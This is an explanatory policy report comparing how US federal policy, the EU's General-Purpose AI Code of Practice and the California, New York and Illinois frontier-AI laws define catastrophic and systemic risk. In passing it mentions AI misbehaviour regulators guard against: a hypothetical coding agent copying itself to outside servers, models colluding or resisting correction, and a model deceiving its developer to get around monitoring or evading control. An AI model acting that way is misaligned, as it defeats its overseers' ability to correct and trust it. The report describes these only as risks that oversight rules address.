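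The stated reason is military usefulness, since commanders cannot rely on a system whose behaviour they cannot predict. The plan also called for new standards of AI assurance, meaning evidence that a system will work as intended, for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, published *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* in 2025. The paper identifies two principles behind the existing frameworks: reliability and "governability", which means that operators can disengage or deactivate a model that behaves in unintended ways.

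Governability is close to the opposite of loss of control, so part of the idea survived under another name, but with a much narrower scope. Suppose a commercial coding agent started copying itself to outside servers. NSM-25's autonomy tests were meant to reveal such abilities before the model's release, whoever its customers were. A governability standard for defence and intelligence systems would matter only if a defence or intelligence agency wanted to use the agent.

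CAISI could still test for autonomy, since the plan's introduction calls for monitoring of "emerging and unforeseen risks" and its reference to new vulnerabilities is broad. But the 2025 documents, unlike both of Biden's, give no clear sign that the government wanted to know whether a model could escape human control.

### From required reports to voluntary tests

In late 2024, the federal government had two ways to learn about a dangerous model. Biden's 2023 order required companies to report on their largest models, and NSM-25 allowed federal agencies to test models directly, subject to "private sector cooperation". Trump's revocation of the order ended the reporting requirement. His administration kept federal testing, which had also been voluntary under Biden.

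A company that began training a model with more than 10^26 operations in December 2024 had to tell the Commerce Department about the run, say who held the weights and share relevant test results. A company that began the same run in August 2025 did not have to report any of this. It could sign an agreement with CAISI and receive expert help, or release the model without contacting the federal government.

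Officials may learn more from direct testing than from a company's written report, because government experts can try attacks that the developer never thought of. But testing is voluntary, and if a company declines, officials learn only what it publishes or what intelligence agencies discover. More companies have still agreed to testing, including Google, Microsoft and xAI in 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

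CAISI cannot regulate, but its evaluations might prompt other agencies to issue rules, according to the law firm Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan*. The president also retains powers under the Defense Production Act, the legal basis for the reporting duty, because the revocation did not change that statute. In March 2025, the White House told Congress that the national emergency over malicious cyber activity, the basis for Biden's proposed rules on foreign cloud customers, was still in effect. A future president could bring back similar duties without a new law, though companies might challenge them in court.

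### The administration's reasons and its critics

The administration mainly argued that regulation would slow American companies in a race with foreign rivals. The Action Plan claims that Biden's order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime" and that AI is too important to "smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". It also quotes Vice President Vance's warning that heavy regulation would unfairly benefit incumbents, presumably because large companies can afford lawyers and compliance staff more easily than start-ups can. This concern is reasonable for regulation in general but fits the reporting duty poorly. The duty applied mainly to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which very few companies could afford to train, and it did not restrict what they could release. The concern fits the lower threshold for biology models better, since that threshold could have reached small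 laboratories.

Lutnick made a different complaint, that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He promised that these standards would no longer limit innovators, then said in the next sentence that CAISI would keep commercial systems "secure to our national security standards". Carvao (2025), of the Harvard Kennedy School, called this language "somewhat contradictory". A month later, in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics* (2025), he argued that the new name marked a shift from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability to speed and global competitiveness.

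MacKenzie saw more continuity, and in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a post for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, presented the change as a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". The lists of risks support this view for weapons and cyberattacks, where CAISI's work closely matched its predecessor's, but support Carvao's view for autonomy and civil rights, which are harder to present as threats from an enemy.

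The Action Plan relieved several specialists. *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025), written for the Institute for Law & AI, singled out the section on national-security evaluations for praise, but warned that the plan's value would depend on how agencies carried it out. Caleb Withers of CNAS said that the federal AI safety institute's survival had been in doubt, and hoped the plan would help it recruit staff and work with industry. He was more sceptical of the plan's approach to ideological bias, because a model's political leanings often emerge from its training data without any decision by the developer, and a test for "top-down" bias might miss them.

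Civil liberties groups had more to object to after Trump replaced NSM-25. The White House claimed in 2026 that the old memorandum had burdened the government's adoption of AI with "ideological mandates" and encouraged dependence on single suppliers. The privacy organisation EPIC replied, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), that the new text only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties. That dispute is mainly about the government's own use of AI, whereas the loss of NSM-25's rights tests affects what the government learns about models sold to the public.

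The Action Plan also criticised some of the international work from which the EU had drawn its list of risks. It named the G7 among bodies where too many efforts had produced burdensome regulation or "vague 'codes of conduct'" that promoted cultural agendas at odds with American values. Biden had welcomed the G7's code for AI developers less than two years earlier. Michael Depp of CNAS thought the change was mostly in tone, since Washington had long been sceptical of binding international rules on AI. He pointed out that the United States had itself proposed many vague codes of conduct.

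## July 2025: the EU Code of Practice names four risks

The European Commission published the Code of Practice on 10 July 2025, thirteen days before the White House published its AI Action Plan. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues turned the AI Act's broad definition of systemic risk into ten commitments and an appendix on how to recognise such a risk. Every signatory must assess four named risks and look for others.

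### How Appendix 1 defines a systemic risk

The appendix begins with five types of risk, which match the five interests in Article 3(65), from public health to society as a whole. It then gives examples that signatories must draw on when they list the risks their model might pose. These include major accidents, threats to critical infrastructure, concentration of power, sexual images made without consent, and harm to public mental health, privacy, the environment and "non-human welfare".

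The next part covers the characteristics that make a risk systemic. Three are essential, and all come from Article 3(65): the link to high-impact capabilities, the impact on the Union market and the spread across the value chain. Six more only contribute to the assessment:

- the risk grows with the model's capabilities
- it grows with the model's reach
- it can materialise faster than people can respond
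- it can set off other risks or chain reactions
- the damage is hard or impossible to reverse
- a few people or events can cause disproportionate harm

The Code does not specify how many of the six characteristics a risk should have. Cascades and irreversibility, which Hacker and colleagues wanted regulators to weigh, are on the list, but a risk with these characteristics still does not qualify as systemic without a link to high-impact capabilities.

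The appendix then lists possible sources of risk. Capabilities are what a model can do, such as finding software flaws, planning over long periods or automating AI research. Propensities are what it tends to do, such as inventing facts, showing discriminatory bias or "colluding" with other models. Affordances and other contextual factors are features of the model's setting, such as its access to tools, the level of human oversight and the number of users. These sources can combine, so a model that can write malware is more dangerous if it also tends to resist correction, and more dangerous still if its operator has connected it to a bank's servers.

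The last part lists the four mandatory risks: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Signatories cannot omit any of these by arguing that the risk is not systemic, but they may conclude from their analysis that a particular model adds little to the danger.

For all other risks, the signatory must compile a list of candidates, analyse their characteristics and sources, and decide, largely by its own judgement, which are systemic. It must consider past incidents and near misses, what it knows about similar models, and relevant information from the AI Office or the EU's scientific panel.

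Suppose a provider's chatbot is popular with lonely teenagers, and some become dependent on it. The provider must consider the risk, because public mental health is among the Code's examples. The harm grows with the chatbot's reach and may be difficult to reverse. But a much weaker chatbot could also make users dependent, so the provider might conclude that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities and not assess it further. The provider would have to describe in its report to the AI Office how it identified risks, and the Office could disagree.

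### From scenarios to a decision

A signatory develops scenarios of how each risk it identifies might cause harm. For cyber offence, one scenario might be that a criminal gang with little expertise uses the model to find a flaw in hospital software, then locks the patient records and demands a ransom.

The signatory then gathers evidence. Some of it does not depend on the model, such as research literature, incident databases, forecasts and interviews with experts. The rest comes from evaluations of the model, which may include benchmarks, red-teaming, simulations and human uplift studies. Part of the testing must be open-ended, so that testers can discover unexpected behaviour. In the hospital case, they might give the model a copy of the software and count the flaws it can exploit without help.

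A test result alone does not show how likely an attack is, so the signatory also has to model the steps by which the AI could lead to harm. Finding a flaw may be only one step for the gang, which must also enter the hospital's network and avoid detection. Finally, the signatory estimates the probability and severity of the harm, using either numbers or a qualitative score such as "moderate".

The signatory compares its findings with the risk tiers in its safety framework. Tiers must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, but may also include propensities or risk estimates. At least one tier must be above the model's current level. For cyberattacks, a signatory might set its first tier at explaining known flaws, its second at exploiting them unaided, and its third at discovering and exploiting new flaws in well-defended systems. In the framework, the signatory also describes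 the safeguards each tier requires and estimates when its models will pass the highest tier reached so far. Signatories must define tiers for all four mandatory risks, but may use different criteria for other risks if tiers are unsuitable.

The provider must add a safety margin, because testers may underestimate a model's abilities and users may get around its safeguards. A model that comes close to the third tier in tests might therefore already need third-tier protection.

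A signatory may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it finds each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, take steps such as restricting or withdrawing the model, and repeat the process. An unacceptable result can therefore stop further training.

### Who decides what is acceptable

CSET points out that providers decide for themselves how much risk to accept. The Code sets no maximum probability of a disaster and no common tiers. One company might refuse to release a model that doubled novices' success at planning a biological attack, while a competitor might refuse only if the model increased it tenfold. Both companies would have measurable tiers and could fully follow their own frameworks.

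CSET argues that because providers must set their criteria in advance, they cannot loosen them just before a release. This would be a real change, since CSET reports that recent assessments found almost no defined thresholds for acceptable risk. But providers can update their frameworks, so a company could raise a threshold between models. It would have to record the reason in a changelog and give the AI Office the unredacted framework within five business days.

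The AI Office is a more important check. A signatory must justify how its tiers keep risk acceptable, and adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, so the Office could reject a very permissive threshold even if the company had applied it consistently. Outsiders get much less information than the Office. CSET criticises the Code for requiring providers to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only in limited circumstances, so researchers may be unable to compare companies' thresholds.

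The Code also lets providers do less work if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which makes early judgements matter more. For example, they need not give independent evaluators free access to the new model after release. A model that was on the market before the Code was published can serve as the reference without having gone through the full procedure, if the provider knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable.

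The criticism is correct about who sets the level of risk. But a common numerical limit would be hard to enforce as long as providers can express their estimates in words and scientists disagree about how to calculate them. For now, the Code mainly requires companies to state a limit and defend it to a regulator.

### How the list changed during drafting

The AI Office published the first draft of the Code on 14 November 2024, according to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. A&O Shearman's *European Commission publishes first draft of GPAI code of practice* explains that the draft listed six types of systemic risk and that signatories had to base their risk assessments on that list. Two of the six, automated AI research and large-scale discrimination, are not separate items in the final four. The draft also left room for other risks, such as those to public health, according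 to DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the General Purpose AI*.

| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Listed | Mandatory |
| Cyber offence | Listed | Mandatory |
| Loss of control | Listed | Mandatory |
| Manipulation | Listed | Mandatory |
| Automated AI research | Listed | Included under loss of control |
| Large-scale discrimination | Listed | An example to consider |
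| Public health | A possible addition | One of five types to search |

The first draft treated automated AI research as a separate danger because it could greatly speed up AI development, with unpredictable results, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's draft AI code*. The final Code mostly moved this danger under loss of control, where it mentions models that autonomously create or improve other models as a possible cause. It weakened the treatment of discrimination much more, because a signatory can now consider discrimination and decide that it is not a systemic risk.

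That demotion had happened by March 2025, when the chairs, independent experts chosen by the AI Office, released the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). They had received 354 responses to the first draft and 336 to the second, from industry, academia and civil society. In the third draft, signatories committed to "selecting" the systemic risks significant enough to need further assessment. That month, several members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act protested to the Commission that the Code was making protections voluntary when legislators had meant them to be compulsory. The final text replaced "selecting" with "identifying" and tied the search to the five types in Article 3(65), but it did not return discrimination to the mandatory list.

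Companies were pressing in the other direction. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reported their complaints that the EU's digital rules were too burdensome. Those complaints alone do not show that lobbying caused the change in how the code treated discrimination.

The Code gives no explicit reason for choosing these four risks. It refers to "international approaches", but Recital 110 includes bias in its own summary of those approaches. The risk procedure offers a better explanation, because each mandatory risk needs tiers based on capabilities, and discrimination is mainly a matter of what a model tends to do. Samwald and colleagues classify "discriminatory bias" as a propensity, and a more capable model may well be less biased than its predecessor. Discrimination may also fail the specificity test that Hacker and colleagues criticised.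 Persuasion is a capability that can improve with each new model, which probably helped keep manipulation on the list.

This would fit Carey's expectation that the drafting process would favour risks that engineers can measure. But it does not explain why the four exclude all other risks to fundamental rights. The Code's list of capabilities includes those that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights". A model that could read and summarise a whole country's private messages would threaten privacy because of its capabilities, and a provider could define tiers for that. The mandatory list mentions rights only as something that manipulation could undermine.

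### Who counts as a provider

Eight days after the Code, the Commission published guidelines on which companies the rules cover. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The consultation paper had suggested 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised the figure because its examples below 10^23 were research models from non-commercial groups. The test is only indicative. For example, a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even if its training used 10^24 FLOP.

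The provider is usually the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. If a developer uploads its model to another company's website, the developer remains the provider. A developer outside the EU can avoid this role by clearly excluding the EU from the model's distribution. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, that company becomes the provider. Using a model internally can also count as placing it on the market if that use is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU.

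A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if it changes the model significantly. The Commission's indicative threshold is one third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, a modification would have to use more than 10^25 FLOP. An ordinary fine-tuning run of 10^23 FLOP uses about a hundredth of that, so the original developer would remain responsible. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original training compute, the threshold for a systemic-risk model drops to a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The Commission admits that few modifications currently meet the test.

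The guidelines also bear on whether high-impact capabilities are enough to put a model in the systemic-risk category. The Commission lets a provider argue that a highly capable model poses no systemic risk, which partly supports Hacker and colleagues' reading of the Act. But the provider cannot base that argument on safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, because the underlying risk still needs continuous assessment.

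### Who signed

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, and Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha from Europe. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were not listed. The safety chapter concerns only the few companies whose models have systemic risk, so the number of signatories overstates its reach. Other companies can sign the chapter, but they have no duties under Article 55.

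Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter. It said in July 2025 that it supported AI safety but thought other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation, and it called the copyright provisions an overreach. The company must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules.

Meta refused to sign any of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. His second complaint has some basis, since the Act does not mention the Code's risk tiers or forecasts of future capabilities, but the Code officially only gives guidance on existing obligations. The Commission expects companies that do not sign to explain their compliance measures, for example by comparing them with the Code's, and warns that these companies may receive more requests for information.

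The Commission promises to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the Code, and it may reduce fines for commitments they have carried out. This is less legal protection than some early accounts suggested. CSET wrote that the Code offered a "presumption of conformity", meaning regulators would assume that a company following it complied with the Act, but the guidelines reserve that presumption for harmonised standards, which are detailed technical rules written by European standards bodies.

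### The Code and guidelines up to December 2026

The Commission does not appear to have revised either document by December 2026. The Digital Omnibus mainly delayed the rules for high-risk systems, and general-purpose models have remained subject to the Act's duties since August 2025, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). On 28 October 2026, the Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study of one part of the Code. It interprets the existing text on who within a company must oversee, own, monitor and independently check systemic risks, and recommends priorities for putting those roles in place.

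Both documents may still change. The Commission can amend or withdraw the guidelines as technology and enforcement develop, and it describes codes of practice as temporary tools until harmonised standards are ready.

The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. One set of requests concerned the safety and security of models, independent evaluations, and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models.

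## September 2025 to July 2026: three US states define catastrophic risk

California enacted the first state law on frontier AI safety on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill. New York and Illinois later adopted the law's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word. All three states set a minimum amount of harm, in both casualties and dollars, while federal documents of the period listed dangers without setting a minimum.

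### The veto of SB 1047

The vetoed bill, SB 1047, aimed to prevent what it called "critical harms" (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). According to CSIS, these were mass casualties from CBRN weapons, other mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and grave harm to public safety and security, which had no numerical threshold. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of at least $100 million, and models fine-tuned with at least 10^25 operations at a cost of at least $10 million.

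It would have imposed much heavier duties than the later law. Developers would have had to keep the ability to turn off the models they controlled, and to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Companies that rented out computing power would also have had duties. OpenAI and many others in Silicon Valley opposed the bill.

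Newsom objected more to which models the bill covered than to which harms it covered. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill imposed strict standards on even basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether the system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. But he agreed with Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view that the state had no role in matters involving national security.

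Wiener's SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, does little to meet his main objection. It still selects models by size and does not consider where they are used. The duties changed more, shifting from shutdown and liability to disclosure. Newsom had commissioned an expert report on frontier AI policy after the veto, and the report, published in June 2025, emphasized transparency. The state Senate gave SB 53 final approval by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states.

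### What counts as a catastrophic risk

SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will "materially contribute", in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also give expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, carry out a cyberattack or one of several serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

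Suppose a man with little training makes a nerve agent with detailed help from a frontier model and releases it in a railway station, seriously injuring 80 people. If the developer could have foreseen such an attack, the risk would almost certainly meet the definition of catastrophic risk, though slightly different facts could put it outside the definition.

The risk might not have been foreseeable if no expert had thought that a model could supply the missing steps, and it might not have been material if experts had considered the attack but thought it very unlikely. The statute doesn't define "foreseeable" or "material". It therefore sets a minimum severity for the harm but no minimum probability, so two developers could disagree about whether a one-in-a-million chance of 10,000 deaths is a material risk.

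The words "materially contribute" exclude trivial help, as when the man had used the model only to translate the label on a bottle. But the model need not be the main cause of the harm, since any such attack also depends on the attacker and his supplies. The contribution can come from the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model, so the definition also applies before release. If the man had run a copy stolen from a badly protected server, the developer's storage of the model might count as a material contribution.

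If the attack injured exactly 50 people, it would fall below the casualty threshold. Deaths and serious injuries probably count together, so 30 deaths and 21 serious injuries would meet it. The statute does not define "serious injury", so it is unclear whether lasting psychological trauma would count.

The $1 billion threshold is an alternative to the casualty threshold. Property can be "tangible or intangible", which presumably includes data and trade secrets. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count, so a $3 billion fall in the railway's stock-market value after the attack would be excluded. Income lost while the station was closed might not count either, because it is not obviously damage to property.

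The requirement of a single incident may exclude more harm than either numerical threshold. Four attacks in four cities with 20 serious injuries each would injure 80 people, but a court might treat them as four incidents. The statute does not define "single incident", so a prosecutor could argue that one coordinated campaign qualifies. It is equally unclear whether a model that steals $100 from each of 20 million bank accounts, or $2 billion in total, has caused one incident. But if 60 chatbot users harmed themselves over a year after separate conversations, the law would almost certainly not treat their injuries as one incident.

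California's closed list excludes some disasters that are large and sudden enough to meet the rest of the definition. For example, if a model used across a hospital network recommended the wrong dose of a drug and 60 patients died in one night, the deaths would fall outside the list because the model would not have helped with a weapon or evaded anyone's control, and an honest error would not count as murder. President Biden's 2023 order and the EU's Code both allowed for dangers they did not list, but California developers do not have to consider any others.

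The definition concerns risks rather than past events, however, so a developer assessing its model has to consider how bad an attack could plausibly be. If an attack injures 45 people, the risk may still have been above the threshold, because the same attack in a busier station might have injured 100.

California also requires developers to report some events with far fewer than 50 casualties. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes a single death or bodily injury caused by stolen model weights or loss of control. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, provided the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The 50-casualty threshold therefore limits the risks developers must assess in advance more than the incidents they must report.

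### The three exclusions

The most important exclusion covers information that is already public "in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model". This resembles the idea of uplift, but because other foundation models don't count as sources, a developer cannot defend its model by pointing out that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. The baseline therefore does not rise each time another company releases a dangerous model.

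"Substantially similar form" is harder to apply. Most of the steps for making a pathogen might be available across dozens of scientific papers written for specialists. A model that combined them into one protocol and corrected a novice's mistakes would arguably provide something no public source does. The exclusion also covers only information, so it doesn't protect a developer whose model itself carries out a cyberattack with publicly available tools.

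Another exclusion covers "lawful activity of the federal government". If the military used a frontier model to disable an enemy's power grid, the developer would not have to treat that as a catastrophic risk. Unlike the EU's military exclusion, this one also covers the ordinary work of civilian agencies. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body.

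The last exclusion covers harm caused by a model in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. It seems to exclude very little, because the main definition already requires a material contribution. It may reassure developers whose models are a small component of someone else's product.

### A number instead of "significant impact"

The AI Act requires a "significant impact on the Union market" and leaves regulators and courts to decide what is significant. Suppose criminals direct a model to attack three hospitals, and it does so with little supervision. Four patients die, and the damage comes to $200 million. California would not treat harm on this scale as catastrophic, and if the criminals had neither stolen the model nor lost control of it, the developer might not have to report the attack. In the EU, the same attack could well count as significant,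 and a provider could not exclude it on the grounds that too few people had died.

A numerical threshold is easier to argue about in court, but it gives developers less certainty than it appears to, because nobody can predict whether a future attack would injure 49 people or 51. This uncertainty hardly matters for biological weapons, because a model that gives expert help with a contagious pathogen could plausibly contribute to thousands of deaths. The threshold probably matters most for cyberattacks, extortion and theft, where one incident can be very serious and still cost much less than $1 billion.

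California's test is wider than the EU's Article 3(65) in one respect, because it does not require a risk to be specific to the most advanced models. Its exclusion for public information also does not cover information available only from other foundation models. The difference has little practical effect on CBRN risks, which signatories of the Code must assess anyway.

### Which models and developers the law covers

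SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", meaning developers that have trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. The threshold of 10^26 operations includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. If a developer spends 8 × 10^25 operations on the original training and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the model is covered.

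A small company that fine-tunes another developer's frontier model is probably not covered, because a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, the threshold amount of computing power. In the EU, however, a large enough modification can make that company the provider.

Under SB 53, every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses, and report critical safety incidents. It must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Only a "large" frontier developer, which together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, must also write a safety framework and publish summaries of its risk assessments. Only large developers face civil penalties. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, although CSIS says it would apply from January 2027. The revenue test determines only who has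 the fuller duties, but CSIS treats it as a condition for any coverage.

SB 1047 would have based its full duties on the cost of training a model, while SB 53 bases them on the developer's revenue. This change favours companies that have raised a lot of money but have few customers. A start-up that raised $2 billion and spent $300 million of it on training one model would have had the full duties under SB 1047. Under SB 53, it has only the basic duties until its revenue passes $500 million, however capable its model is.

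The law does not cover most specialised models, whatever their size. To count as a foundation model, a model must be trained on a broad data set, produce general output and be adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A protein-design model trained only on biological sequences would probably meet none of these criteria. Biden's order set a lower threshold for such models, but the state laws do not.

In May 2026, CSIS used Epoch AI's data to count three models above 10^26 operations: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. CSIS concludes that SB 53 would in practice cover only those three models and their two developers. The EU's presumption would cover about six times as many models, because it also includes the fifteen or so between 10^25 and 10^26 operations.

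That conclusion is too strong, because the training compute of many closed models is not public. METR lists Anthropic and Google among the companies that the state laws govern, although neither has a model among the three. The law does not depend on outside estimates, since each developer knows how much compute it has used, but regulators may struggle to verify a company's claim that it is just below the threshold.

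From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. It must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Only the legislature can change the definitions. The review does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk, so the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion will stay in place unless legislators choose to change them.

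### What New York and Illinois changed

New York's legislature passed a considerably different version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California enacted SB 53. That version covered models that had used more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. CSIS adds that it also covered cheaper models made by distillation, in which a small model is trained on the outputs of a larger one. Legislators probably had in mind DeepSeek-R1, a cheap and capable Chinese model released that January.

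Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, but only after agreeing changes with the legislature. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the law's original article with one based on SB 53, so accounts of RAISE written in 2025 mostly describe provisions that never took effect.

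| | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | RAISE as passed, June 2025 | SB 53, final RAISE and SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum harm | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage, but no number for grave harm to public safety | 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control listed | No | No | Yes |
| Training compute | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
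| Financial test | Model cost at least $100 million | Model cost more than $100 million | Developer's revenue above $500 million, for the fuller duties only |
| Smaller models | Some fine-tuned models | Some distilled models | None |

The amendment therefore narrowed RAISE's coverage but widened its definition of harm, by halving the casualty threshold and adding loss of control. A deadly incident with 70 victims would meet the final law's threshold but not the 2025 version's.

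The final text of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, on the State Senate's website, has the same causal test, list of conduct and exclusions as SB 53. It applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York, which is a weak limit for any model available over the internet. It exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the act gives the Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules. The department might use that power to clarify terms such as "material" and "single incident", which California has left to developers and, eventually, the courts.

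Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to WTTW's *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026), although Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the date as 7 July. The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, keeps California's definition of catastrophic risk, its compute and revenue tests, and the rule that lost share value does not count. It mainly adds a yearly independent audit, which does not change the risks a developer must consider.

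California's law has a second, wider definition of catastrophic risk for protecting whistleblowers. It includes dangers from any foundation model that a frontier developer makes, not only its frontier models, so an employee who warns that a smaller model could help someone build a weapon may be protected. Illinois uses the ordinary definition for its whistleblower protection, and CSIS points out that New York's final RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions.

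New York and Illinois leave more room than California for revising the definition itself. Their agencies must publish yearly reports, starting in 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois, with any updates they recommend to the law as a whole. A New York official could therefore use the report to propose lowering the casualty threshold or adding another kind of conduct to the definition.

### Arguments over the narrow definition

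California's legislators wrote in the findings at the start of SB 53 that they mainly wanted to alert the public to serious risks from "the very most advanced" systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Senator Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the Illinois law, spoke of putting safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. There is good reason to require preparation for mass-casualty attacks in particular, because a company cannot undo one by correcting its model afterwards.

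Supporters can also point out that the definition does not have to cover every harm from AI, because other laws can. In the month before he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known risks from AI. SB 53 leaves duties under other laws in place. On this view, a frontier safety law that also covered discrimination, privacy and deepfakes would duplicate existing rules and distract the people who test models for weapons risks. But separate laws usually address harms that legislators have already seen. They may not protect against a new kind of societal harm from a more capable model, which the EU's open-ended search might find.

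The political record also supports the narrow approach, but only weakly. CSIS found that the most demanding state bills failed while modest ones became law, and suggests that SB 53 created a "lock-in effect" once New York had a finished text to copy. But SB 1047 differed from SB 53 in so many ways that its defeat is weak evidence about definitions. Its opponents were worried about liability and the shutdown requirement, and Newsom did not criticise its definition of harm in his veto message.

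His criticism of size-based coverage is still the strongest objection to the laws that followed. In SB 53's findings, the legislature concedes that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and that more legislation may then be necessary. Waiting is reasonable if the danger grows slowly and legislators notice it in time. But if a developer found a way to train a dangerous model with a tenth of the compute, the model could be in use long before the legislature next met to change the threshold. CSIS recommends that states consider a power to designate individual models, like the EU's. An early draft of SB 53 included a cautious version, under which the attorney general would have reported such dangers to the legislature but could not have extended the law without its approval.

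Lowering the casualty threshold would do little for critics who want state law to cover the wider harms in the EU's definition. If California reduced it from 50 people to one, developers would have to assess many more cyberattacks and violent crimes, but they still wouldn't have to assess discrimination or election manipulation, because neither is on the law's list of conduct.

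## April to October 2026: a voluntary federal regime built on cyber capabilities

While the states were adopting a definition based on deaths and financial damage, the federal government wrote one based on hacking ability instead. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview prompted the federal definition. In April 2026, Anthropic released the model only to a limited group of companies and institutions, warning that it was too good at finding software vulnerabilities to distribute more widely (Wingrove and Metz, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, 2026). In June, President Trump signed an order that lets the National Security Agency (NSA) use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models the government should see early.

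### How Mythos changed federal policy

Mythos could reportedly identify thousands of vulnerabilities across major operating systems without human help, according to CSIS. Attackers and defenders can both use such a model, so it matters who gets it first. If a hospital's software supplier has the model a month before criminals do, it can repair the flaws they would have exploited. Anthropic's restricted release gave defenders a head start, and the federal regime later adopted much the same arrangement.

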